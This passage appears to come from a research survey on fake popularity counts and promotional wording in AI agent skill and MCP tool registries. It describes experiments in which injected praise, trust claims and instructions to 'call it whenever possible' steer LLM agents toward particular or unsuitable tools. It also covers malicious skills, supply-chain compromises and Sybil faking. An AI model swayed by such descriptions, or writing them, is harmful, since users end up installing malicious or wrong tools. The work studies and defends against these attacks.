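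Security reviewers have treated such rules as a safety feature. In April 2026, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *find-skills* (2026), an audit published on skills.sh, rated one copy safe and described its checks of installs, source and stars as "strong safety guidelines". These checks make the agent more careful, but attackers can buy or generate installs and stars.

Another version of the skill, on skills.sh, presents search results without first checking their quality. If the user agrees, the agent installs the skill with an option that skips the confirmation prompt. A version of *find-skills* for an agent called MicroClaw, also on skills.sh, has the agent compare what each skill does, which other tools it needs and which platform it assumes, then recommend the best fit and one fallback. This workflow doesn't use installs or stars, so fake counts can't affect the choice at this stage, but it also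 doesn't check for malicious skills that fit the task well.

### Popularity claims in descriptions

Faghih and colleagues tested popularity claims directly. They started with 258 requests from a standard benchmark, each of which needed one tool. For each request, they offered the model two copies of that tool that were identical except for a number in the name and a sentence added to one description. They ran every pair in both orders, which gave 516 trials per model, and recorded how often the model called each copy correctly. A model could call both, so the two percentages can add up to more than 100:

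| Sentence added to one copy | GPT-4.1: with / without | Qwen2.5-7B: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 GitHub stars | 59.1% / 50.0% | 37.8% / 38.2% |
| Over 10,000 GitHub stars | 57.0% / 51.2% | 37.6% / 38.0% |
| Over 100,000 GitHub stars | 57.8% / 49.6% | 37.4% / 37.8% |
| Trusted by over 10,000 users | 56.8% / 45.3% | 38.4% / 37.8% |
| Trusted by over 100,000 users | 57.9% / 45.0% | 38.2% / 37.8% |
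| Trusted by over 10,000,000 users | 57.4% / 45.2% | 37.6% / 38.4% |

GPT-4.1 used the copy with the claim 11 to 29 percent more often, while Qwen2.5-7B's choices hardly changed. The size of the number made almost no difference to either model, so a publisher who invents 1,000 stars does about as well as one who invents 100,000 and is less likely to arouse suspicion. Developers, even those who notice only orders of magnitude, would react quite differently to those two counts.

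In a larger comparison of ten models, the claim of 100,000 users had its clearest effect on o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. o4-mini used the copy with the claim in 58.8 percent of trials and the other copy in 27.3 percent. The averages for all ten models were 51.8 and 43.6 percent. o4-mini also reacted more strongly than the others to the sentence "Trusted by OpenAI". Faghih and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify such preferences, but this remains a guess because they tested only one model designed mainly for reasoning.

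Other sentences in a tool's description increased its use much more than popularity claims did. GPT-4.1 used a tool described as "actively maintained" more than four times as often as a copy without that phrase. The ratio was over seven to one for a sentence with a claim that the tool was the most effective and an instruction to call it whenever possible. When that sentence competed with the claim of 100,000 users, o4-mini never used the tool with the popularity claim in the trials.

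Wang tested a vaguer kind of claim, such as "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers", on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Each model had to call exactly one of two tools. Wang made all descriptions about the same length and ran each pair in both orders. The main analysis covered 11 kinds of task for nano and three for mini. The popularity phrase raised the tool's share of choices by 18 percentage points for nano and 16 for mini.

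A superlative such as "world-class" added 31 and 39 percentage points to the tool's share. A description that combined popularity with a superlative, an endorsement and a promised benefit added 44 and 43 points, raising the share from about half to at least 90 percent. A checkable fact about the tool, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped about as much as one superlative.

In a final test on three other kinds of task that Wang had set aside, the combined praise still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini, but no single type of praise had a statistically clear effect. The test could reliably detect only effects of 16 points or more, and in some comparisons only those above 26, so it could easily have missed an effect of the size seen for popularity. In an earlier, exploratory experiment, the popularity phrase influenced DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini but not Claude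 Sonnet 4.6.

The same exploratory experiment had a "star rating" condition, which gave the tool a three-star label marking it as a commercial partner. The label made models less likely to choose the tool. It didn't represent popularity or user reviews, so the result doesn't show how agents respond to GitHub stars or user ratings.

### When praise leads to the wrong tool

Choosing the more popular of two equally good tools does little harm, so Wang also tested whether praise could lead a model to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much praise it had. But when the tool's numerical limit was too low, the combined praise raised nano's wrong choices from 16 to 51 percent and mini's from 0 to 21 percent.

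The worst results came from a task with a 300 MB file. One tool accepted files up to 5 MB and the other up to 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80 percent of the time with it. The different units may have contributed to the errors, but six tasks with numerical limits are too few to establish that.

The way the listing presented the limits also mattered. With praise on the unsuitable tool, nano chose correctly in 49 percent of trials when the limit was in the description's ordinary text and 75 percent when it had its own labeled field. When Wang removed the praise, those figures rose to 84 and 88 percent, so the labeled fields helped mainly by reducing the effect of the praise.

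One result is more reassuring for security. With the combined praise, nano chose a tool that asked for unnecessary personal data only 3 points more often, and mini never chose such a tool. However, the requests explicitly said that the task needed no personal data. Real users rarely add that, and a malicious tool is unlikely to disclose what it collects.

Wang also worked out why publishers would keep adding praise. Suppose that two equally good tools compete and that praise multiplies a tool's odds of being chosen by κ. If only one publisher adds praise, its share rises from 1/2 to κ/(1 + κ). If the other publisher already praises its tool, adding praise raises one's own share from 1/(1 + κ) back to 1/2. The gain is the same in both cases:

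gain = κ/(1 + κ) − 1/2

The combined praise had a κ of about 23 for nano, which gives a gain of 0.46, or 92 percent of a publisher's fair share of one half. Adding praise benefits a publisher whatever the other publisher does, as long as the gain outweighs the effort and expense. Once both have added it, their shares are equal again and the agent can no longer use the praise to tell them apart. Popularity claims could become uninformative in the same way, because they are equally easy for honest and dishonest publishers to make and so fail Spence's condition that a useful signal be harder for the dishonest to send.

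### Experiments on other wording

Two further experiments included claims of trust but didn't isolate popularity. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite a tool's name and description over up to ten rounds to get agents to choose it. The experiment used ten tasks, each with five suitable tools and 100 requests. The model revised the wording after each round based on how often the agent had chosen the tool. An attacker in a real registry could use public usage counts as feedback instead.

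With five tools, each should get about 20 percent of the choices. Rewriting the target tool's description raised its average share to between 34 percent (Llama 3.1) and 82 percent (DeepSeek) across the six models. The researchers compared this with adding four fixed sentences to the original description. One was "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide," and the others said that the tool was the most effective, that OpenAI trusted it and that it was actively maintained. Adding these sentences worked better than rewriting for five of the six models, and the share reached 89 percent with Grok 3 Mini. Because the four sentences were added together, we can't tell how much the claim about 100,000 users contributed.

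As a defense, Sneh and colleagues had the agent's own model paraphrase every tool description in neutral language before choosing. With Grok 3 Mini, this reduced the fixed sentences' share of choices from 89 to 23 percent. It worked less well against the rewritten tools, which still got 49 percent of DeepSeek's choices.

Saha and colleagues tested agent skills instead of single functions. They made four altered copies of each of their 100 ClawHub skills, adding one sentence to each copy's description: an exaggeration of the skill's abilities, an instruction to choose it, a claim that it was up to date, or a claim that it was trustworthy. "This skill is trusted by all agents" came closest to a popularity claim. Agents using GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B then chose between the original and an altered copy, with five requests per pair and 2,000 trials per model. On average,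 the agents chose the altered copy 77.6 percent of the time.

The added sentence may not fully explain the agents' preference. In the examples that Saha and colleagues print, the altered skill also has "-pro" at the end of its name, as in "travel-manager-pro". In their sample test scenario, it is listed before the original. If the altered copy had the better name and was listed first in most trials, the agents might have favored it even without the added sentence.

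Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, did not test popularity claims, but their results show how such claims might compare with ordinary design choices. They gave five models sets of two, three or five tools that differed in just one respect: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the input fields. The five tasks included sending email and placing an order. To separate the effect of a change from that of the tool's position, they used this model:

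P(choose tool i) = exp(βx_i + γ_i) / the sum of exp(βx_j + γ_j) over all tools j

Here x is 1 if the tool has one version of the feature and 0 if it has the other. β is the effect of the x = 1 version, and γ is the advantage of the tool's position in the list. If two tools have equally good positions, the one with x = 1 has exp(β) times the odds of being chosen.

Input fields had the largest effects. Among the statistically clear results, the median β was 3.82 for input fields, which multiplies the odds by about 46, and 1.48 for server names, which multiplies them by about four. When an agent chose between two email tools, renaming one tool's "to" field "recipient_id" cut the tool's share of choices to between 1 and 10 percent, probably because the new name suggests an ID number instead of an address. Renaming the field "receiver" left the share between 35 and 51 percent. An honest publisher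 can therefore lose nearly all of an agent's choices through an awkward field name, and an attacker can gain them by naming fields carefully, without claiming anything false.

### The agent's preference for certain positions

Sorting by popularity has another effect on agents, because many models tend to choose the first tool listed. When Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two tools with the same description and inputs, it correctly used the first in 80.2 percent of trials and the second in 13.6 percent. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second. In Wang's tests with identical listings, the first tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher for both GPT-5.4 models.

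The preference can vary between tests of the same model. In Wang's exploratory tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second of two neutral listings 79 percent of the time. When Li and colleagues gave the same model two tools for placing an order that differed only in their names or descriptions, it always chose the first. The two studies used different tasks and settings. A high rank probably helps a tool with most models, but an attacker can't tell from these results how much it would help with a particular agent. Most of the tests also used only two tools, whereas a registry search may return many more.

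Position matters less when the agent has a clear reason to prefer one tool. Li and colleagues added a field for copying in a second recipient to one of two otherwise identical email tools. When the request asked to copy someone in, all five models chose the tool with that field every time, even when it was listed second. Wang found that nano's preference for the first tool disappeared when only one of the tools covered the right region.

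A malicious copy of a popular tool can have almost exactly the same name, description and input fields as the original, so these give the agent no reason to prefer either one. The agent may then choose whichever is listed first. If the registry sorts by downloads, an attacker can put the copy first by faking more downloads than the original has.

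## What real popularity says about safety

Even honest counts would be evidence of safety only if popular tools were safer. There are two good reasons to expect that they are. The more people use a tool, the more likely one of them is to notice harm and report it. A large count also takes time to build, so it can help people tell an original from a recent imitation.

The first reason depends on how easy the harm is to notice. If each of n users independently has a chance q of noticing and reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If, for example, one user in a thousand would notice and report a skill that deletes files, the chance of a report is about 10 percent after 100 users and over 99 percent after 5,000. But if only one user in a million would notice and report a skill that quietly copies a password, the chance after 5,000 users is about 0.5 percent.

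The 386 malicious skills found on ClawHub in early 2026 illustrate the second reason. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), one publisher, hightower6eu, uploaded 354 of them. These included skills named with misspellings of ClawHub, such as "clawwhub", and at least 31 copies of a skill called auto-updater with random characters after the name. Those copies averaged about 16 downloads each, so an established updater with thousands would have stood out. This comparison only works when there is an established original, because a new, legitimate skill also has few downloads.

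Evidence from npm supports this second reason. Databricks, a data and AI company, studied about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* reports that 7 percent were legitimate packages that attackers had compromised, and that these accounted for more than 99 percent of recorded downloads. Someone who installed only heavily downloaded packages would have avoided almost all the packages that attackers had created themselves, but not the compromised ones.

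The contrast is probably exaggerated. Databricks recorded each package's monthly downloads when it scanned the package, so new packages had had little time to gain downloads. The figures for established packages included downloads of earlier, clean versions.

### Downloads without feedback

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, collected all 65,175 public listings on ClawHub on June 22, 2026. The median skill had 515 downloads, but a few heavily downloaded skills raised the average to about 957. The most downloaded 10 percent of skills accounted for 46.93 percent of all downloads, and the top 1 percent accounted for 21.36 percent.

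Few of these downloads led to a star or comment. Only 1.72 percent of the listings had a comment, and 77.86 percent had neither a star nor a comment. Half of all listings had at least 515 downloads, so at least 27.86 percent had that many downloads but no stars or comments.

Some people may have inspected a skill's files and said nothing, or reported a problem privately. But if a user did notice harm, the next visitor was unlikely to find a warning on the page. By June, ClawHub had also stopped showing the text of comments and displayed only their number.

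### Malicious skills with thousands of downloads

Some malicious skills had download counts that would have reassured many users. OpenSourceMalware found some of hightower6eu's skills among the most downloaded on ClawHub. Jason Meller of the password manager company 1Password found that the most downloaded skill at the time he looked led users to malware. Messina's *1Password warns* quotes Meller's description of an ordinary-looking Twitter skill whose instructions began with a "required dependency". The dependency's installation links led to the attackers' servers.

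*Anatomy of a Deception* (Cohen, March 2026) describes a skill called omnicogg that gained over 5,000 downloads within 19 days of its listing, about ten times the median that Xiong and Zhang found in June. The skill was advertised as a way to connect an agent to Reddit, Spotify, GitHub and other services. Its README was padded to about 22 MB and contained a disguised command that downloaded and ran a program from an attacker's server.

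These counts may be inflated. When Cohen's report came out on March 6, ClawHub still had the flaw that let Silverfort add downloads at will, so omnicogg's publisher could have done the same. The 60 or so copies of a YouTube skill from hightower6eu averaged only about seven downloads each, and a handful of crawlers fetching every new listing would produce that many.

The same uncertainty affects npm. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports on eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. The 40,000 downloads over three years don't necessarily mean that a great many users failed to notice the malware. They average 5,000 per package, and Tenable's plainest test package would have reached 5,000 from automated traffic alone after about 37 versions. *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before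 Removal* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a package with millions of downloads, some or most of which may also be fake.

Such cases are therefore weak evidence about how often real users overlook malware.

### Whether popular skills stay listed

If users noticed harm and registries acted on their reports, one might expect the skills that stay listed to be safer. Xiong and Zhang used a rank-biserial correlation to test whether downloads predicted which skills would stay. This correlation is the chance that a randomly chosen skill that stayed has more downloads than a randomly chosen skill that disappeared, minus the chance that it has fewer.

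| Skills compared | Correlation | Chance that the skill that stayed had more downloads (ignoring ties) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial sample from March 2026 | −0.19 | 40% |
| All June listings, followed until July | +0.20 | 60% |
| June listings created by March 20, followed until July | −0.35 | 32% |

Age probably explains much of the difference between the two June results. Of the listings created after March 20, 3.3 percent had disappeared by July, compared with 1.5 percent of the older ones. The newer skills had also had less time to collect downloads, so in the combined data, skills with few downloads looked more likely to disappear. Once Xiong and Zhang adjusted for age, skills with more downloads had lower odds of staying listed. The odds were 19 percent lower per standard deviation of log downloads in the full June set and 53 percent lower among the older skills.

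Xiong and Zhang measured only whether a skill's listing was still there, which they call "continued visibility". An author can delete a harmless skill, and a registry can remove one for reasons other than malware, so these results don't mean that popular skills are dangerous.

Unsafe skills can also stay listed. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, found that omnicogg was still available for download in mid-May, more than two months after Cohen had exposed it. Anyone measuring continued visibility over those months would have counted it as a skill that stayed.

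Xiong and Zhang advise registries not to build downloads or stars into a lasting score. A score fitted to the full June data would have rewarded downloads, but one fitted to the older skills would have penalized them.

### Popularity and signs of malice

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, looked at the skills' contents instead. They scanned 6,309 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp, in July and August 2026. A language model read each skill's files, and an agent ran nearly all the skills in an isolated environment. The researchers recorded signs of malice separately from risk, meaning how much harm the skill's access could allow even if its author was honest. They then compared three popularity bands on each site:

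| | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of malice, ClawHub (by downloads) | 4.6% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Signs of malice, skillsmp (by stars) | 5.8% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| Risk, ClawHub (by downloads) | 62.4% | 68.5% | 69.6% |
| Risk, skillsmp (by stars) | 35.5% | 38.0% | 42.6% |

On skillsmp, the share of skills showing signs of malice had no trend with star count. On ClawHub, the most downloaded skills showed signs of malice less than half as often as the least downloaded, although only the difference between those two bands was statistically clear. Pandey and colleagues conclude that neither pattern supports using popularity as a safety signal. That seems right for stars but a little too strict for downloads, since halving the risk would be useful to a user.

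Removals alone could produce the ClawHub pattern. A malicious skill that ClawHub removes after a week never reaches the highest download band. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) describes a related bias in its own study of 31,132 skills, which had to leave out 7,353 whose repositories were gone. If removals do explain the ClawHub pattern, a high download count is still informative, but mainly because it shows that a skill has been around for a while, which the publication date shows more directly.

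The sample also limits what the figures can show, because Pandey and colleagues left out the most popular skills and those that hardly anyone used. About a third of the skills with signs of malice were offensive security tools, which have both legitimate and harmful uses.

Risk rose with popularity on both sites, probably because widely used skills do more and so need more access. Xiong and Zhang similarly found that skills with at least one comment showed signs of an average of 2.92 out of twelve kinds of privileged access, compared with 2.32 for skills without stars or comments. A popular skill may therefore be less likely to be malicious but able to do more damage if it is.

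### Popularity and unintentional flaws

An honest author can also leave a flaw that an attacker later exploits. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for such flaws in all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and reviewed the main results by hand. One travel skill inserted city names directly into a system command. If an agent copied the destination from an email, an attacker could write a command in the email instead of a city name.

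Li, Guo and colleagues confirmed flaws in 381 skills. Six months later, those skills had a median of 1,154 downloads, compared with 1,041 for the whole registry. Of the flawed skills, 13.6 percent were in the most downloaded tenth, compared with 10.0 percent of the skills used for comparison. Mirrors inflate download counts, but the researchers report that install counts showed the same pattern. The differences are small, and more useful skills may contain more code and therefore more mistakes. These findings do not support the idea that such flaws get fixed when a skill has many users.

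*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the code of 14,353 MCP servers from the official registry for patterns that suggest security weaknesses. Most of the serious findings concerned servers that accept network connections without proper restrictions, so the study measures carelessness more than malice. Kraishan checked 294 of the findings by hand, and only 56 percent of those were real problems.

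Stars had almost no rank correlation with the number of findings (0.008). Kraishan also divided the servers into ten equal groups by stars. The top group had the smallest share of servers with serious findings, at 7.5 percent, compared with 11.1 percent overall. The second group from the bottom had the largest share, at 18.6 percent. Kraishan suggests that those servers might be visible enough to attract users but not enough to attract scrutiny. However, about half of all the servers had no stars, so the bottom two groups must both consist entirely of servers with zero stars, and popularity can't explain a difference between them.

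Stars looked more useful in a regression that took other differences between servers into account. Leaving out its weaker terms, the result was approximately:

odds of a serious finding ∝ (1 + stars)^(−0.25) × (1 + files)^0.66 × (1 + repository age)^0.32

All else equal, the odds of having a weakness are about one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. But popular servers also tend to be larger, and having roughly 13 times as many files would cancel that advantage. The model explained little of the variation between servers (a pseudo-R² of 0.05), so even a user who knew all these numbers couldn't predict well which servers had weaknesses.

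### When a popular package turns malicious

Past use is even weaker evidence about a version that nobody has used yet. On August 4, 2026, an attacker added malware to keyv, a popular JavaScript library for storing data, and to eight related packages. Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack* traces this to the takeover of the maintainer's GitHub account. The packages were among those infected by a worm called ChainDrop. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counts more than 400 affected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a higher figure.

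The two billion installs are the packages' usual monthly total, not the number of infected computers. They reflected the kind of genuine popularity users are told to look for, but almost all were of earlier versions. Popularity probably makes this kind of attack more likely, since taking over a package with millions of users gives an attacker access to far more computers than taking over an obscure one.

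Compromises are still uncommon for any one package. Databricks found three waves of them, in May, June and August, and only a few compromised packages a month otherwise. A popular package may therefore be a reasonable choice on most days, but its download count won't show when an attacker has taken it over.

MCP servers can change in a similar way. Kraishan found that 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had moved a remote service to a different host while keeping the same name in the registry. Most of these moves were probably routine. But the protocol doesn't notify people who have already installed a server when it moves, and a hostile move would leave the server's star count unchanged.

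### How much faking reverses the signal

As in the earlier example with 1,000 installs, enough faking can turn a high count into a warning. Another invented example shows how little faking that takes. Suppose that a registry has 10,000 tools and 5 percent of them are malicious. Without faking, 20 percent of the benign tools and 2 percent of the malicious ones pass 1,000 installs. Attackers then fake enough installs to raise the malicious share that passes:

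| Share of malicious tools that pass | Malicious tools that pass | Benign tools that pass | Chance that a passing tool is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no faking) | 10 of 500 | 1,900 of 9,500 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 100 of 500 | 1,900 of 9,500 | 5.0% |
| 50% | 250 of 500 | 1,900 of 9,500 | 11.6% |

If no one fakes installs, requiring at least 1,000 reduces the risk of choosing a malicious tool from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. The requirement becomes useless once malicious tools meet it as often as benign ones, which takes fake installs for only 90 more tools. If half the malicious tools meet it, a user who follows the rule faces more than twice the risk of one who picks at random. The tools below the threshold are then safer, with 3.2 percent malicious.

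The 5 percent is close to the 5.4 percent of skills that Pandey and colleagues classed as suspicious or malicious, but estimates vary widely. Unit 42 cites an early estimate by the security company Bitdefender, which put the share at about 17 percent of the OpenClaw skills it analyzed. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills, judged 49 (1.9 percent) likely to be malicious. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed malicious behavior in 157 of 98,380 skills (0.16 percent). That figure is closer to a minimum because the paper used a stricter standard of proof. With a base rate of 0.16 percent, the last row of the table would show a risk of 0.4 percent, 2.5 times the average.

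The example also favors honest counts by assuming that benign tools pass ten times as often as malicious ones. In Pandey and colleagues' ClawHub sample, 3.6 percent of all skills showed signs of malice, compared with 2.0 percent in the highest download band. Attackers could raise that band's rate to 3.6 percent by using fake downloads to add only about 17 malicious skills for every 1,000 already there.

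## Detecting fake counts and discounting them

Popularity counts can stay useful if a registry filters out most fake events. A registry can apply up to six defenses before adding an install or download to the public total: a login, a rate limit, a duplicate filter, a search for suspicious patterns, a discount on suspicious counts, and a human review. skills.sh doesn't require a login, so it depends mostly on the later defenses.

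### Logins, rate limits and duplicates

A login links each event to an account, so the registry can check the account's other activity and block the account if necessary. But one person can open many accounts, as the sellers of fake GitHub stars do. Traupman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, mentions discouraging this by making every new user complete a demanding computation or pass a CAPTCHA. Such obstacles slow down scripts but don't necessarily make accounts expensive.

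A rate limit caps how many requests one source can send in a given time. It stops very fast scripts, but slower ones can still inflate the count unless the registry also removes duplicates.

Because skills.sh removes duplicates only within each hour, one machine could still add 24 installs a day to the same skill. A daily filter would reduce that to one, but users would have less privacy because the site would have to keep their fingerprints for a day instead of an hour. To count each machine only once a year, the site would need to keep a year of records about who installed what.

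### The five checks on skills.sh

After seeing people inflate their install counts, Vercel built an AI agent that periodically analyzes all install records using five checks. In the table, the suspicious patterns come from Vercel, while the innocent explanations and the ways to avoid detection are possibilities that Vercel doesn't discuss.

| Check | Suspicious pattern | Possible innocent explanation | How a faker could avoid it |
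|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Installs arrive evenly around the clock, unrelated to any outside event | Users live in many time zones | Send fewer requests at night |
| Installs per user | The skill has many more installs per user than average | A company keeps reinstalling it on new machines | Use more addresses |
| Coordinated surges | Supposedly unrelated repositories surge together, with similar sets of users | A popular article recommends all of them | Promote them at different times |
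| Client fingerprints | The same fingerprint appears from constantly changing addresses | Many people use the same version of the install tool | Run the real install tool |
| Outside traces | Installs rise without tweets, READMEs or Discord discussions | Colleagues share the skill privately | Post about the skill |

A skill that fails several checks is much more suspicious than one that fails only one. Vercel gives the example of a new skill from an unknown repository that appears in the top ten with no sign of where its users came from.

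The fingerprint check on skills.sh uses JA4, which summarizes how a program opens an encrypted connection, so it identifies the software better than the person. Thousands of honest users with the same version of the install tool could share a fingerprint. The check probably works best against a script that imitates the tool's web requests but opens connections differently. A faker who runs the real tool through many IP addresses would be harder to detect.

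It is also unclear how the agent counts distinct users. According to Vercel, the agent reads every install event, including an anonymized identifier. But the skills.sh privacy page lists only a short fingerprint, which the site discards after each hourly count. If that fingerprint is the identifier, the agent can't match installs from the same machine across different days. It could compare installs with users only within a single hour, and the duplicate filter has already removed the repeats within that hour. Vercel may have changed the system between writing the two descriptions, or it may keep another identifier that the privacy page doesn't list.

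Most of the checks also rely on the assumption that people install skills. An AI agent might find a skill through a search and install it at 3 a.m. on a rented server, without anyone having mentioned it online. A thousand such agents could produce real installs that are spread evenly through the day, have identical fingerprints and leave no traces elsewhere. As agents choose more of their own tools, it will become harder to tell real use from fake with these checks.

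### Discounts, exclusion and human review

When the agent flags a source, it writes a report with the pattern it found, the statistical evidence, a severity score and a recommended action, which is to reduce the inflated count with a mathematical function in mild cases or remove the source from the leaderboard in severe ones.

Vercel doesn't publish the function. An invented one shows how a discount could work:

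displayed installs = 1,000 + √(installs − 1,000), for counts above 1,000

If a discount cut a skill's displayed installs from 41,000 to 1,200, it would remove nearly all the benefit of faking 40,000 of them. But if all 41,000 were real, the skill's author would lose 97 percent of an honest count.

A person at Vercel reads the report and confirms or dismisses it. A confirmed action becomes a rule in the database queries that calculate the public numbers, so the site applies it automatically from then on. Vercel keeps the raw install records unchanged when it merges the counts of renamed skills. If it does the same here, it could delete a mistaken rule and restore the original count, but not the users the skill lost while its rank was too low.

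According to Vercel, the agent learns what to look for from confirmed cases and refines its thresholds using dismissed ones. But reviewers never see the fake campaigns that the agent misses, so the system can't learn from them this way. Vercel could estimate how much the agent misses by sending fake installs to its own test skills and counting how many the agent catches.

Vercel doesn't disclose how many skills the agent has flagged, how many of those cases reviewers dismissed, or how much faking the agent misses. These figures matter because even a good detector can flag more skills with genuine counts than with fake ones. Suppose 1 percent of the 45,000 skills Vercel had tracked had inflated counts, and the agent caught 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the rest. It would flag 405 skills with inflated counts and 891 with genuine ones. If reviewers then caught nine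 out of ten mistakes, about 89 honest authors would still face a penalty.

### Harm to honest tools

Wrongly discounting a skill's installs can also reduce the real installs it gains afterward, because a lower rank means fewer people see it. Authors whose skills suddenly become popular are especially at risk. The test by Zhang and colleagues, for example, flagged many of AutoGPT's stars from the month the project went viral. Vercel doesn't mention notifying authors or letting them appeal.

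A rival can also deliberately get an honest tool falsely accused by sending it fake stars or installs. The campaign filter that He and colleagues built into StarScout ignores unrequested fake stars when they are a small share of a popular project's total, but it protects smaller projects less.

Suppose an honest project has 400 stars and gains 20 a month. A rival buys it 100 fake stars for $10, the cheapest seller's price in 2024. If StarScout recognized all 100 as fake, they would make up 83 percent of that month's new stars and 19 percent of the total. The project would exceed all the thresholds for a fake star campaign, even though its owner had done nothing wrong.

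The rival's expected profit from this attack is:

profit = d × B − c

Here c is the cost of the fake stars, d is the chance that the registry detects them and penalizes the project, and B is what the penalty is worth to the rival. Better detection raises d, so it makes this attack more profitable.

Registries can avoid the problem by subtracting only the fake events, so the rival gains nothing. But publishers who inflate their own counts then risk only the money they spent. If a campaign costs $10 and the registry catches 90 percent of campaigns, faking is still profitable whenever an undetected campaign is worth more than $100.

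A sensible compromise would be to subtract all fake events but penalize a publisher only when there is evidence that the publisher arranged them. For example, login records might show that the publisher and the fake accounts used the same computer. GitHub has such data about its accounts, but skills.sh has much less evidence because its install reports are anonymous.

### Why one person can pass for many

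A patient faker could probably avoid all five checks on skills.sh. With 1,000 addresses, someone could install a skill about 33 times a day for a month, once from each address and mostly during the daytime, and write a few posts about it. Vercel can make this slower and more expensive, but without a login it can't verify that the 1,000 apparent users are different people.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) explains why this problem is hard to solve. Douceur considered a network whose members know one another only through messages. He proved that, without a central authority to check identities, one member can always pretend to be several, except under conditions unrealistic in a large network.

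In such a network, two members can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone. Suppose a registry asked everyone who installed a tool to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop one minute. An attacker with 200 times as much computing power could solve 200 puzzles in that minute and pass for 200 users. In general, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can present ρ identities.

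Even that limit holds only if everyone solves the puzzle at the same time. Otherwise, a laptop could solve puzzles one after another and pass for 1,440 users a day. Registries can't test everyone at once, because people install tools at all hours.

Attackers can also create fake accounts when existing users must vouch for new ones. If each newcomer needs ten users to vouch for them, an attacker who gets ten fake accounts accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. An attacker with no accepted accounts could still use a different name with each group of ten honest users. With 1,000 honest users who don't coordinate their checks, this could produce 100 fake identities.

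A registry could check identities centrally, which Douceur's proof doesn't rule out. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. In practice, someone has to check manually or in person, which is expensive for a large system. The central authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities. A registry that verified passports could make Sybil accounts much rarer, but many people would probably not want to show a passport to install a free skill.

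Registries that count IP addresses rely on a weaker kind of central authority, the organizations that allocate the addresses. Douceur warned that such systems can become less secure when internet addressing changes. His example was a privacy feature in IPv6, the newer addressing system, that weakened the link between addresses and central allocation.

Even perfect identity checks would not stop all fake popularity. In a review of social media research, He and colleagues note that some sellers of likes and followers pay crowds of real people. Those people could pass an identity check honestly.

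### Which scores resist extra accounts

A registry that can't prevent Sybil accounts might try to calculate popularity in a way they can't manipulate. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) examines when this is possible. According to Traupman's summary, Sybil accounts can manipulate any symmetric reputation system. In a symmetric system, scores depend only on the pattern of connections between accounts, so renaming the accounts doesn't change the scores.

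Suppose accounts A, B and C star tool T, and A and B also star each other's projects. An attacker creates accounts A′, B′ and C′ and a tool T′, then copies every project and star. The copied pattern is identical except for the names, so a symmetric system must give T′ the same score as T. This is true of a plain star count and of a score that gives extra weight to stars from popular developers, because the attacker can copy those developers' accounts too.

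An asymmetric system treats some accounts differently from the start. For example, a registry could start with a reviewer it trusts and let accounts pass limited amounts of trust to one another. Suppose the reviewer gives account A 5 points to pass on. A gives 4 points to a legitimate tool, T, and mistakenly gives 1 point to an attacker's account. The attacker opens 1,000 more accounts, and all 1,001 endorse another tool, T′. A star count would rank T′ far above T. Under the trust system, T′ gets at most 1 point, because all its trust must come from the 1 point A gave the attacker.

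Traupman cites a scheme by Feldman and colleagues that uses maximum flow, the mathematical version of this idea. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) confirms that Cheng and Friedman found certain asymmetric systems to be Sybil-proof. It also proposes stronger requirements for networks whose members do work for one another, such as file sharing.

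However, asymmetric systems give no points to a new author with no connection to a trusted account, no matter how good their tool is. The scores also depend on which accounts the registry chooses to trust, and an attacker who steals a trusted account can pass on its points.

### Removing stars and penalizing fakers

Platforms can discourage faking by deleting purchased stars, as GitHub apparently did with most of the stars in the experiment by Shen and colleagues. A startup that wants a high count for years then loses the money it spent, but deletion does little to deter an attacker who needs the stars for only a few days.

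Legal penalties may also deter some companies. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) bans selling or buying "indicators of social media influence" that the seller or buyer knew or should have known were fake. The ban applies to buyers only if the indicators materially misrepresent the buyer's influence or importance for a commercial purpose, but it applies to sellers if customers could use the indicators that way.

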